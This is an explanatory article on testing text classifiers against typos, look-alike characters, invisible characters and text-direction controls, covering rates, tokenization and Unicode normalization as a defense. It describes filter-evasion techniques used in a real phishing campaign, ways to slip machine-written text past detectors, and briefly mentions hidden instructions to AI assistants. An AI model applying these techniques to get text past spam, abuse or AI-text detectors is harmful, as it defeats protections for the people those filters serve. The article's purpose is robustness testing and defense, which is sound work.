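# Single-technique perturbation tests of text classifiers: typos, look-alike characters and the choice of strength

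## What a single-technique perturbation test measures

A single-technique perturbation test measures how much worse a text classifier performs after someone alters its input in one way. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate, positive or negative review, human-written or machine-written. The alteration might be a swapped pair of letters, a space in the middle of a word, or a Cyrillic а in place of a Latin a. The tester applies one kind of alteration at a chosen rate, runs the classifier on the altered texts and compares its performance with that on the originals. A spam filter, for example, has to cope both with people who type badly and with people who misspell on purpose.

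### Score, threshold and tokens

Most classifiers produce a score, which a rule then turns into a label. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a score from 0 to 1, representing the probability that it is spam. Emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the second does if the threshold is 0.95. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed spam. Commercial services work the same way on other scales. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested one service that scores messages from 0 to 10, where the vendor recommends treating anything above 6 as spam, and another that scores them from 0 to 6, where the vendor recommends treating anything above 3 as spam.

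An edit changes the classifier's score, but testers mostly count labels, so the result depends on the threshold. Suppose a misspelling lowers an email's spam score from 0.99 to 0.60. The email is still labeled spam if the threshold is 0.5, but with the same edit and the same model, it reaches the inbox if the threshold is 0.95. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small experiment on a filter for text messages, records the spam probability after each edit, so it captures such shifts even when the label doesn't change.

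Before a classifier scores a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the pieces that the model takes as input. The phishing detector in Sajad (2025), *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, is typical. It first lowercases the email and removes extra spaces, which is called normalization. The tokenizer then splits the text into words and word fragments and replaces each with a number. A small language model turns the numbers into one value per label, and a final step converts those values into probabilities.

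Character edits can harm a classifier by changing how the tokenizer splits the text. A common word may be a single token that appeared thousands of times in the training data. Changing one letter may split it into two or three fragments that seldom appeared together there. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be less robust to such noise than those that use smaller pieces throughout.

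### One technique, one rate, two runs

The tester starts with texts whose correct labels are known, runs the classifier on them and records its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. The tester then chooses a technique, meaning one precisely defined way to edit text, and a perturbation rate, the share of characters or words that the test is set to edit. A script applies the technique to every text, usually at random positions. The tester keeps the original labels, assuming that a few typos do not turn spam into legitimate mail, and runs the classifier again. The result is the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

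*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) follows this recipe on two language tasks, one of them sentiment classification. It uses typo rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, gives every model the same edited examples, and reports the loss as a percentage of each model's clean accuracy. Other testers report the loss in percentage points. The choice makes little difference for a strong classifier and more for a weak one. For example, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested Laya, an open model, on sorting short Portuguese requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted. With typos in 10% of the words, the accuracy of a version of Laya trained further on this task fell from 0.973 to 0.944, a loss of 2.9 percentage points, or 3.0% of its clean accuracy. The accuracy of the version without that training fell from 0.732 to 0.686, a loss of 4.6 points, or 6.3% of its clean accuracy.

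The rate also needs a unit. Brom's 10% refers to words. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of mental-health prediction from online posts, gives each character its own fixed chance of an edit, from 5% to 25%. At 10% per character, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so roughly 41% of such words change. Two tests described as "10% typos" can therefore differ about fourfold in the number of words they change.

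Testers apply techniques separately mainly to identify the cause of a drop in accuracy. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, which scored 90.3% on clean film reviews. The paper then searched for the single most harmful edit in each review, using one technique at a time. Accuracy fell to 64.1% with swapped letters, 59.2% with deletions, 54.3% with letters replaced by their keyboard neighbors and 46.2% with insertions. With all four techniques available, it fell to 45.8%. Insertions alone therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as all four techniques together, which could not be seen from the combined result alone.

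Separate tests with random edits also take little compute and are easy to repeat, because the editing script needs no access to the classifier. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares methods of training language models. It applies four typo operations at five severities each, saves the corrupted files once and uses them for every model. The paper calls this a fixed benchmark, "rather than an adaptive attack that is re-optimized for each model".

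That phrase names one thing such a test leaves out. A saved file stays the same after the defender repairs the filter, whereas a spammer tries something else. Combinations of edits are missing too, and their effect is hard to guess from the separate results. Brom also ran a mixture of typos, swapped words, missing accents, lowercasing and lost punctuation. On the Portuguese requests, the mixture at the 10% setting cost the weaker version of Laya 8.6 points, against 4.6 for typos alone. For Jev, a commercial classifier, the mixture and the typos alone both cost 1.1 points. (Brom's typos are themselves a small family, a group of techniques that work by the same mechanism: neighboring keys, deletions, doubled letters and transpositions. A tester who wanted to know which of these did the harm would have to split them.)

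### Average case and worst case

A classifier has two accuracies on edited text, and much confusion about robustness comes from reporting one and drawing conclusions about the other. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label. Let $S_r(x)$ be the set of all edited versions of $x$ that a technique permits at rate $r$, and let $D_r(x)$ be the random procedure that picks one of them. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

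Average-case accuracy is the accuracy over random permitted edits:

$$A_{\text{avg}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_r(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

Worst-case accuracy is the accuracy when every text receives its most harmful permitted edit:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \min_{x' \in S_r(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

Pruthi and colleagues define robustness to misspellings by the second formula. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents the same two formulas as training goals, but with errors in place of correct answers. The minimum is 0 if any permitted edit produces a wrong label, so worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy.

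The basic test draws one edited version of each text and uses the share of correct labels to estimate the average case, $A_{\text{avg}}$. More texts or more draws make this estimate more precise, but they don't make it an estimate of $A_{\text{worst}}$.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. In a made-up example, two filters label 100 texts, each with 1,000 permitted edits. The first filter mislabels every text under 20 of the edits. The second mislabels two texts under every edit and the other 98 under none. Both have an average-case accuracy of 98%, and a test with one random edit per text will give a figure close to that for either filter. But worst-case accuracy is zero for the first filter and 98% for the second.

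Real sets of permitted edits are much larger. *Robust Encodings* (2020) allows one edit inside each word, with the first and last letters fixed, and counts 431,842,320 versions of the sentence "the movie was miserable". A thousand random draws would cover about 0.0002% of them, which is plenty for estimating an average but almost useless for finding a minimum unless harmful edits are common.

Robey and colleagues, who work with images, propose a measure in between that counts an input as a failure only when more than a chosen share of its random perturbations cause errors. With that share at 5%, the first filter in the example passes on all 100 texts. At 1% it fails on all of them, while the second filter passes on 98 at either setting. Few published tests of text classifiers use such a measure. It requires several draws per text, but the example suggests that it can reveal a difference between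 two filters that a single draw cannot.

### Accidents and opponents

People run perturbation tests to learn whether a classifier tolerates accidental noise, such as typos made on a phone, or whether it resists an opponent who wants a wrong label. The AI Act's robustness rules for high-risk systems, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, address the two separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorized third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err.

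For accidental errors, average-case accuracy under random edits is close to what we want to measure, provided the edits resemble the mistakes people make. An adversary chooses the edits, so the relevant accuracy is lower. It can still be above worst-case accuracy because, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, a real adversary may get only a few tries at the classifier.

Brom's results for the better version of Laya show that accuracy under random typos can be a poor guide to accuracy under deliberately chosen ones. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points, or 29 more errors per 1,000 requests. Many applications could tolerate that. Brom then took 200 of the Portuguese requests and searched for the typo that most lowered the probability of the model's original decision. One such typo changed the decision on 27.5% of the requests, two changed it on 59% and three on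 77.5%. The comparison is slightly rough because the first figure is a net loss of accuracy, while the others count all changed decisions, including some that were wrong to begin with. But clean accuracy was 97%, so this can explain very little of the gap. Even decisions with high probabilities were vulnerable. Among those that changed, the median probability before the attack was 0.9999.

The pattern is older than these models. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) began by observing that leading classifiers were vulnerable to worst-case perturbations but relatively robust to random noise.

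A small average drop does not show that a classifier is reliable even on accidental errors. Brom also set thresholds on clean text so that the decisions the model made alone would be right at least 95% of the time, with the less certain ones left for review. On text with typos or mixed noise, the decisions that the better version of Laya made alone fell below 95% accuracy in 11 of 12 conditions. Whether a 2.9-point drop is tolerable depends on what someone has promised based on the results on clean text.

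A large drop in accuracy under random edits shows that a classifier is vulnerable to both accidental errors and deliberate attacks, because worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average-case accuracy. An opponent would not need skill to cause such a drop. A small drop suggests that the classifier tolerates accidental errors, but it does not show how well the classifier would withstand an opponent.

### Invisible characters in the mail

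Opponents of this kind exist, and they work in bulk. Microsoft (2021) described phishing campaigns that broke up keywords with invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen. The largest recent case was discovered by accident. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a detection rule that Microsoft had written to find hidden instructions to AI assistants, spelled out in a little-used range of invisible characters. In February 2026 the rule also began to pick up emails offering business loans, with a single invisible character inside words such as "funding".

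If someone inserts an invisible character between "fun" and "ding", the recipient still reads "funding". A filter that looks for that exact string won't match it, and a tokenizer may split the word at the inserted character. If normalization removes the character first, the insertion has no effect.

The rule matched roughly 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most came from a cluster of about 150 sender domains with names built from words like "capital" and "boost". Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on February 26, fell to almost nothing every weekend, and dropped sharply after May 15. The campaign started before the senders adopted the trick and continued after they stopped using it. A fixed set of edited texts cannot reproduce this kind of adaptation.

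Even so, Microsoft's filters flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on spotting the invisible characters, including sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classification. Microsoft's documentation of the product, Defender for Office 365, divides filtering into four phases, from the network connection to checks after delivery. The models that examine a message's text belong to the third phase, along with virus scans and checks of attachments and links. A perturbation test of a text classifier alone therefore does not measure how well the whole system filters messages.

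The 99% figure also doesn't show how well the component performed, because Microsoft gives no breakdown by layer. The text models may have caught the messages despite the invisible characters, or they may have missed every one while checks on sender reputation caught them. A remainder of just under 1% would still have been more than 20,000 messages on the busiest day, though the rule for invisible characters may have caught some of them. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed the emails, told Microsoft that its own moderation system gave messages the same verdicts with and without the characters, a comparison that applies the basic test to a whole system.

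A tester has to remove the other signals to measure the classifier alone. Salman and colleagues did this for text-message filters by sending spam from a newly registered SIM card. The number had no history, so neither the sender's reputation nor the volume of earlier messages could explain why an app flagged a message.

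## Defining the edits: typos, spacing, look-alike and invisible characters

A script that adds typos to a text needs exact rules for each edit, but researchers have no standard vocabulary for those rules. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) surveyed the field in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* and found no agreed definition of a misspelling and several names for the same thing. They distinguish natural misspellings, collected from real text; artificial ones, produced by a rule; and hybrid ones, which are real misspellings inserted into clean text. Perturbation tests mostly use artificial misspellings because testers can apply one kind of edit at any rate they choose. The survey lists seven kinds of edit, and none of the 23 papers in its comparison used all seven.

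Even a specific name like "keyboard typo" can refer to different edits. In the survey, a "QWERTY" error inserts a character from a nearby key, so "misspell" becomes "mi9sspell". *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) replaces the original letter instead.

### Nine techniques in three families

The table gives a rule for each common technique and applies it to the word "doctor". A code such as U+200B is the number that the Unicode standard assigns to a character.

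| Family | Technique | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling | Adjacent swap | Exchange two neighboring letters that differ | doctro |
| | Deletion | Remove one letter | docor |
| | Insertion | Add one letter | docstor |
| | Keyboard-neighbor substitution | Replace a letter with one from a list of nearby keys | doctpr |
| | Digit-for-letter substitution | Replace a letter according to a fixed list, such as o→0, i→1, e→3 | d0ctor |
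| Changed word boundaries | Inserted space | Put an ordinary space (U+0020) between two letters | doc tor |
| Changed character codes | Homoglyph | Replace a letter with a look-alike from a table, such as Latin o (U+006F) with Cyrillic о (U+043E) | dоctor |
| | Invisible character | Put a code without visible width, such as U+200B, between two letters | looks like "doctor" |
| | Text-direction control | Store the letters in reverse order after U+202E, which forces right-to-left display, and end with U+202C, which cancels it | looks like "doctor" |

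Spelling edits change the characters a reader sees. Boundary edits keep the letters but change where a word begins or ends, for example by removing the space between two words. Character-code edits change the stored text but leave it looking the same, or nearly the same, on screen. A classifier processes the stored text, so in the last row it receives "rotcod" and two control codes.

The boundaries between families are a matter of choice. A zero looks somewhat like the letter o, so "d0ctor" could count as a look-alike edit. The table puts it under spelling because readers can easily see the difference and because practically every tokenizer has both characters in its vocabulary. Anyone who bases a conclusion about "look-alikes" on a test of digits should state that the test used digits.

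TextAttack, a widely used library for such tests, has separate functions for homoglyphs, invisible characters and reorderings. A fourth function, called "deletions", inserts control codes such as backspace and is unrelated to the missing-letter edit in the table. The library's ready-made recipe combines these edits with a search for the most harmful ones, so a tester who wants random edits has to use the functions without the search.

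### What happens to the tokens

Subword tokenizers, which split rarer words into fragments, differ in where they cut. The tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older model for about a hundred languages, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. "Doctor" is a single token, but no piece matches the whole of "doctro", so the tokenizer splits it into "doc" and "tro", as *TokSuite* shows. GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro".

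Multilingual BERT's tokenizer first splits text at spaces, so when a space is inserted into "doctor", no token can cover both halves of "doc tor", whatever the vocabulary contains. A misplaced space can also create a wrong word. In *TokSuite*'s Turkish example, "gün sayısı" ("day count") becomes "güns ayısı", which multilingual BERT splits into four tokens instead of two. One of them is "ay", the Turkish word for "month".

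If the second letter of "doctor" is a Cyrillic о, the first match has to stop after "d", because vocabularies hardly ever contain pieces that mix alphabets. The tokenizer then needs a piece for the о and one or more for "ctor". If its vocabulary lacks the Cyrillic character, this kind of tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single marker for unknown words, so the model receives the same input for "doctor" as for any other word replaced this way. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, describes both wrong pieces and unknown words as outcomes of homoglyphs, invisible characters and direction controls.

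Other tokenizers, including that of BERT's successor RoBERTa, never need the unknown marker because they can fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), about 15 look-alike letters per text got 13% of machine-written texts past a detector based on RoBERTa. The paper attributes this to common tokens becoming rare or unknown ones. In RoBERTa's case they can only have become rare, since its tokenizer can represent any character.

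Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens character and word edits alter across five families of tokenizers. At a 10% rate, replacing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. But when a character edit and a word edit altered the same number of tokens, the word edit shifted the model's internal representation of the sentence about three times as far.

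Some harmful misspellings leave the word as a single token. *TokSuite* changed "week" to "weak", both single tokens, in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of 14 models no longer answered correctly. A misspelling can even produce more usable tokens than the correct spelling. Multilingual BERT converts the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into the unknown marker but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two usable pieces.

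### Models that read characters, bytes or images

If broken tokens cause much of the harm from typos, typos should lower the score of a model that processes single characters by less. Tao and colleagues gave such a model, CANINE, the same additional training as three subword models and tested all four on judging how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its score on unaltered text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With deleted words, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE also differs from the others in its design and earlier training, but the similar results for deleted words make tokenization the most likely cause of the gap.

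The evidence is less favorable for models that read bytes. Replacing one "o" in "doctor" with a Cyrillic "о" lengthens the word from six bytes to seven, and inserting the zero-width space U+200B adds three, so most of the byte sequence stays intact. *TokSuite* trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions. The byte model lost 6% of its clean accuracy to look-alike characters, against an average of 11%. But it lost 17% to English typos, against an average of 15%, and 32% to invisible characters in Farsi, against 24%. The tests use only 40 basic questions in each language, so small differences mean little, but the results give no reason to expect a byte model to withstand every technique.

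A third kind of model, PIXEL, processes text as an image. If a font draws Latin o and Cyrillic о identically, PIXEL receives the same input for both. Sperduti and Moreo report that PIXEL is very resilient to look-alike characters.

### Two early catalogs

Eger and Benz put together the first large catalog of character-level attacks in 2020. They included edits that people can read through, though they had doubts about one of them, the full shuffle. They give the number as nine in the abstract but describe ten:

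- shuffling the inner letters of a word, or all of them
- inserting symbols or spaces
- removing vowels
- cutting off the last letter
- joining words
- keyboard typos
- real misspellings taken from Wikipedia's edit history
- respelling a word by its sound
- replacing characters with similar-looking ones

Some details of the rules matter for repeating the test. For example, vowel removal skips words of three letters or fewer. The inner shuffle covers three-letter words but cannot change them, because they have only one inner letter.

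They tested RoBERTa, then the standard choice, on three tasks. One was labelling toxic comments, measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Inserting symbols at the highest rate lowered RoBERTa's AUC by about 30% of its clean value. Respelling words by sound lowered the clean score by at most 10% on any task. Look-alike characters at the highest rate pushed accuracy below chance on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These figures are for a 2019 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

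The definitions also affect how to read the ranking of attacks, which Eger and Benz warn are not directly comparable. The rate $p$ sets the share of words to attack. For look-alikes, $p$ is also the probability that each letter in an attacked word changes, so about $p^2$ of all letters change. Truncation removes one letter from each attacked word. In a text of five-letter words, both attacks affect about 4% of letters at $p = 0.2$, but at $p = 0.8$ look-alikes affect 64% and truncation 16%. The number of edits could therefore explain much of the gap in performance at $p = 0.8$, but not the gap at $p = 0.2$, where look-alikes lower RoBERTa's score on the sentence-pair task by more than 40% of its clean value and truncation lowers it by about 10%.

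The second catalog came from a social network. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, worked on a classifier for Facebook posts that beg for likes, comments and shares. They collected ten types of edit, some from earlier research and some from public posts whose authors had disguised the text. Applied to "Please like and share", the types include:

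- a symbol between all letters ("P.l.e.a.s.e")
- punctuation in random places ("lik,e")
- spaces in random places ("lik e")
- spaces between all letters ("l i k e")
- several characters that together resemble one letter ("PLE/\SE")

Eger and Benz would count the first four as a single attack, since their list of insertable symbols includes the space. Bhalerao and colleagues separated them because a simple rule can detect and undo a regular pattern such as "l i k e", but "lik e" looks like two words. "Inserted spaces" can thus mean an edit that a defender can undo with one line of code or one that requires a model of spelling. In Bhalerao and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that represented words by short runs of letters fell from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.64 under such edits.

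People who evade filters also alter words in ways that few scripts do. Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered words from real posts and found writers repeating letters ("diiirty"), adding hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and capitalizing part of a word. They also checked whether the output of existing attack tools appears in real comments. TextBugger, which is designed to imitate human misspellings, produced 244 variants of five common insults. Only about half of these had been used by at least 50 commenters on Reddit. For variants of a longer list of offensive words in online news comments, the share was 7%. A filter's performance on scripted edits may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on the edits people make.

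### What "10% typos" leaves open

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator called MulTypo on studies of how people mistype. It supports 12 languages. The user sets a rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then places them one at a time:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.
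2. It picks an operation: 15.25% of typos are insertions, and swaps, deletions and replacements make up 28.25% each.
3. It picks a position, favoring the end of the word and never choosing the first letter.
4. It applies the edit, halves the word's chance of being picked again and continues.

For "doctor", the position weights are 0, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2, so the last letter has a 27% chance of being picked and the second a 13% chance. The program replaces a letter with one from the key directly to its left or right, so o can become i or p. It swaps only letters that a trained typist types with different hands. It can produce "doctro", because the right hand types o and the left types r, but not "dotcor", because the left hand types both c and t.

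Other tests make these choices differently. *Robust Encodings* protects the last letter as well as the first, which rules out the position MulTypo picks most often. *TokSuite* counts four keys as neighbors of s (a, w, d and x), while MulTypo counts only a and d. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of detectors of machine-written text, mixes the same four operations in realistic proportions but allows at most one edit per word and takes letter frequency into account.

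MulTypo can edit a word more than once, so the share of changed words falls below the rate. In a long text whose words are all the same length, a rate of 70% would change a little under 60% of them. Whether edits are scattered or bunched together also matters. When Tao and colleagues kept the number of changed characters fixed, runs of 12 characters altered only about half as many tokens as single scattered changes.

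A tester also has to decide which words the script may edit. MulTypo skips numbers and number words, so that a typo does not change the answer to a math problem. It also skips any word that contains a listed number word. If the English list includes "one", as seems likely, the program never edits "money" or "phone", which would be a serious gap in a test of a spam filter. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) applies its typo rate to tokens instead, counting only those with at least one letter that can change. On programming tasks, it edits only the task description, not the code. A rate of 10% there means 10% of the tokens the script may edit, and those can be a small part of the input.

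Together, such choices can make a bigger difference than the fourfold one between rates per character and rates per word. Suppose a message has 100 five-letter words and the test applies keyboard typos at 10%. Tao and colleagues apply the rate to characters, which changes about 50 letters in about 41 words. Zhao and colleagues apply it to words, which makes ten typos in about ten words. Eger and Benz first select words and then letters within them. If their keyboard typos follow the same two steps as their look-alikes, only four or five letters change, in about four words. The number is low partly because the script considers each word once, selects it with a probability of 10% and stops when it has ten, so it can select fewer than ten words but never more. A paper could describe any of the three tests as "keyboard typos, 10%", even though the number of edits differs tenfold between them.

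Realistic typos seem the obvious choice for a test of accidental errors. Zhao and colleagues asked human judges whether typos from their generator, MulTypo, which follows the keyboard layout, looked natural. Each judge saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simple generator that ignores the keyboard. For English, judges called an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. The difference in MulTypo's favor was significant in all of the 12 languages except Arabic. However, the instructions gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural ones, which may have steered judges toward MulTypo. MulTypo also models only physical keyboards, not touchscreens or autocorrect, so its errors don't represent those in text messages well.

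### Which look-alikes, which invisible characters

A homoglyph test depends on its table of replacements. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of attacks on models that read program code, describes two lists published by the Unicode Consortium. One contains characters meant to have the same shape, and the other contains characters that people often confuse, although they may look different in some fonts. Eger and Benz instead trained a neural network on small images of about 65,000 characters and replaced each letter with one of the 20 characters that the network placed nearest to it. Many of the replacements are easy to see, such as "Ädusrsarīał" for "Adversarial". Bhalerao and colleagues also illustrate their look-alikes with accented letters, as in "Pleãse lîke".

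Accented letters and true homoglyphs can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more robust. Le and colleagues attacked RoBERTa and a version of BERT that removes accents before tokenization, using three sets of abusive comments. Accented letters changed the decision on 99% to 100% of the comments for RoBERTa and on 1% to 13% for BERT. Homoglyphs changed it on 38% to 52% for RoBERTa and on 50% to 68% for BERT. Readers could not explain this reversal if a report called both kinds of change "visual edits".

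*Fall of Giants* (2021), which attacked commercial text-analysis services with invisible characters, counts 24 that an attacker could use. Researchers do not always agree on their names. The table of codes in *BadNL* (2020), a study of hidden triggers in language models, correctly lists U+200B as the zero-width space, U+200C as the zero-width non-joiner and U+200D as the zero-width joiner. *Fall of Giants* calls U+200C a joiner, and Bhalerao and colleagues call it a zero-width space. A cleaning step that removes one of these characters may leave another in place, so a test should report each character's code as well as its name.

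## Checking that the edit reaches the classifier and the reader

Other programs handle the text between the editing script and the model, and any of them can undo or change an edit. If the script saves its output in an old encoding, question marks may replace Cyrillic look-alikes. A web form may delete invisible characters. Salman and colleagues, who tested filters by sending real text messages, could not get text-direction controls delivered by SMS. A tester who doesn't check the text that reaches the model can get a plausible score for an edit the model never received.

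An edit that reaches the model intact can still spoil the test if people can no longer read the text or would now label it differently.

### What normalization removes

The normalizer, which comes with the tokenizer, is usually the last program to change the text before tokenization. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation of a widely used tokenizer library, lists the normalizer as optional, so some models clean their input thoroughly and others don't clean it at all.

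Several cleaning steps use Unicode's normalization forms. NFD splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a separate code for the accent, and NFC rejoins them. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace variants of a character with the ordinary version. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, NFKC replaces the single code for the joined letters "ﬁ" in "ﬁne" with separate codes for "f" and "i". The table shows which edits each step cancels.

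| Step | Edits it cancels | Edits it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting control and format characters | Zero-width spaces and joiners, backspace codes | Reversed letters between text-direction controls |
| Replacing unusual spaces with ordinary ones | No-break and other special spaces between words | Ordinary spaces inside words |
| Stripping accents (after NFD) | Accented letters, such as ã for a | Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes |
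| Lowercasing | Random capitals | Everything else |
| NFC | Different encodings of the same accented letter | Nearly everything |
| NFKC | Styled letters such as 𝔗 for T, full-width letters, ligatures | Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width spaces |
| Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters | The homoglyphs in the mapping table | Homoglyphs missing from the table |

None of these steps corrects a swapped letter or removes the space in "doc tor". Typos and inserted spaces therefore reach almost any classifier without a spelling corrector. An edit to character codes may or may not reach the classifier, depending on the settings.

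The original BERT's cleaning, for example, combines several steps. The source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* first deletes control and format characters and turns every kind of whitespace into ordinary spaces. It then strips accents and lowercases the text. By default, it strips accents only if it also lowercases, so the cased version of BERT keeps them. A report that names the model only as "BERT" therefore leaves unclear whether accented letters reached it.

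Cleaning can also remove the characters that hide an edit from the reader but leave the edit itself in place. For example, if "doctor" is stored as "rotcod" between two direction controls that make it display correctly, BERT's normalizer deletes the controls and leaves "rotcod".

### One zero-width space, two tokenizers

If a spammer inserts a zero-width space (U+200B) between the "fun" and "ding" of "funding", BERT's normalizer deletes it, so the model receives the same tokens as it would for the unedited word.

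RoBERTa's byte-based tokenizer has no such cleaning step. Because it separates letters from other symbols before it looks for tokens, "fun" and "ding" can't end up in the same token, and the invisible character adds at least one token between them. (In a long text, such additions can also push the end past the model's length limit.)

An appendix to *Adversarial Text Normalization*, a paper from Meta (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022), shows the consequences. Five models had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. On the first of three test sets, zero-width characters cut RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 35.5%, roughly what guessing among three labels would achieve. BERT's scores were the same with and without the characters on all three sets, at 53.8%, 44.8% and 44.0%. The edit almost certainly never reached BERT, since a model that received different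 input would be unlikely to produce the same score on all three sets, which have 3,200 examples in total.

Letters in decorative fonts, however, lowered BERT's score on the first test set from 53.8% to 36.4%, while another model, ALBERT, fell only from 63.0% to 62.3%. This is probably because ALBERT's tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones, whereas BERT's uses NFD, which leaves them unchanged. Yet zero-width characters lowered ALBERT's score to 31.9%. Some normalizers replace an invisible character with an ordinary space instead of deleting it, which turns a test of invisible characters into a test of inserted spaces.

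### Why NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters in place

NFKC does not reliably remove look-alikes, though people sometimes rely on it for that. It merges compatibility equivalents, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines as characters that represent the same abstract character, even when they look different. NFKC therefore merges a full-width A with an ordinary A, since they are the same letter in two widths. It keeps Cyrillic а and Latin a apart because they are different abstract characters from different alphabets, even though they look the same. Merging them would also damage Russian text.

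In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, 41% of machine-written texts got past the RoBERTa-based detector when homoglyphs replaced 20% of the characters. Normalizing the texts with NFKC left that figure at 41%, while a lookup table that turned common look-alikes into Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

A tester can't assume that a classifier applies even NFKC, because NFKC can change the meaning of text. For example, it turns the formula "i⁹" into "i9". The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC mainly for identifiers such as usernames.

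For look-alikes there is a separate standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. It includes a table that assigns each confusable character a prototype, for example Latin c for Cyrillic с. To find out whether two strings look alike, a program computes a "skeleton" of each. For ordinary left-to-right text the steps are:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
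2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, including the zero-width space.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. For example, "paypal" in Latin letters has the same skeleton as a version with two Cyrillic а's, so a website can refuse the altered version as a username.

Skeletons are meant for comparison, though, and make poor input for a classifier because the table also changes ordinary characters. Its prototype for the digit 1 is a lowercase L, so a spam filter that worked on skeletons would get "l" for every 1 in a price. In a 2021 version of the standard, the Unicode Consortium wrote that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

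Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested this use of the table by comparing all 1,861 of its mappings to basic Latin letters and symbols with a hand-picked list of 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek letters. The full table removed 98% of the substituted characters and the short list 62%. But the full table altered 15% of the clean texts in one collection, compared with 3% for the short list. It also made four of nine detectors of machine-written text flag more clean human writing, while the short list did so for none. The short list restored detection about as well, to between 86% and 104% of the rate on clean text, compared with 80% to 105% for the full table.

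Even a good short list misses some look-alike characters. The attack on that collection replaced capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, but the list covered only the Greek one. Mostly for this reason, cleaning restored only 31% of the texts exactly, although the cleaned texts were almost identical to the originals.

The order of the steps also affects the result, because NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, while the confusables table turns it into f. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the developer paultendo counts 31 such conflicts and publishes separate tables for programs that apply NFKC first and programs that don't.

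### How much cleaning changes the score

Bitton and colleagues built their normalizer as a defense that developers could put in front of an existing model without retraining it. It deletes invisible characters, maps look-alikes and decorative letters back to plain ones, and restores censored words that are on a list, such as "k\*\*\*". It also counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If there are more than a set number and the word doesn't look like a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins consecutive single letters.

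They tested it on hate-speech classifiers that earlier researchers had already trained on examples written to fool such models. The script drew new settings for every text, editing 30% to 100% of the words and 10% to 40% of the characters. These are the scores of the classifier that did best on the clean version of a set of 4,120 posts:

| Edit | Without the normalizer | With the normalizer |
|---|---|---|
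| None | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Zero-width characters | 51.0% | 81.3% |
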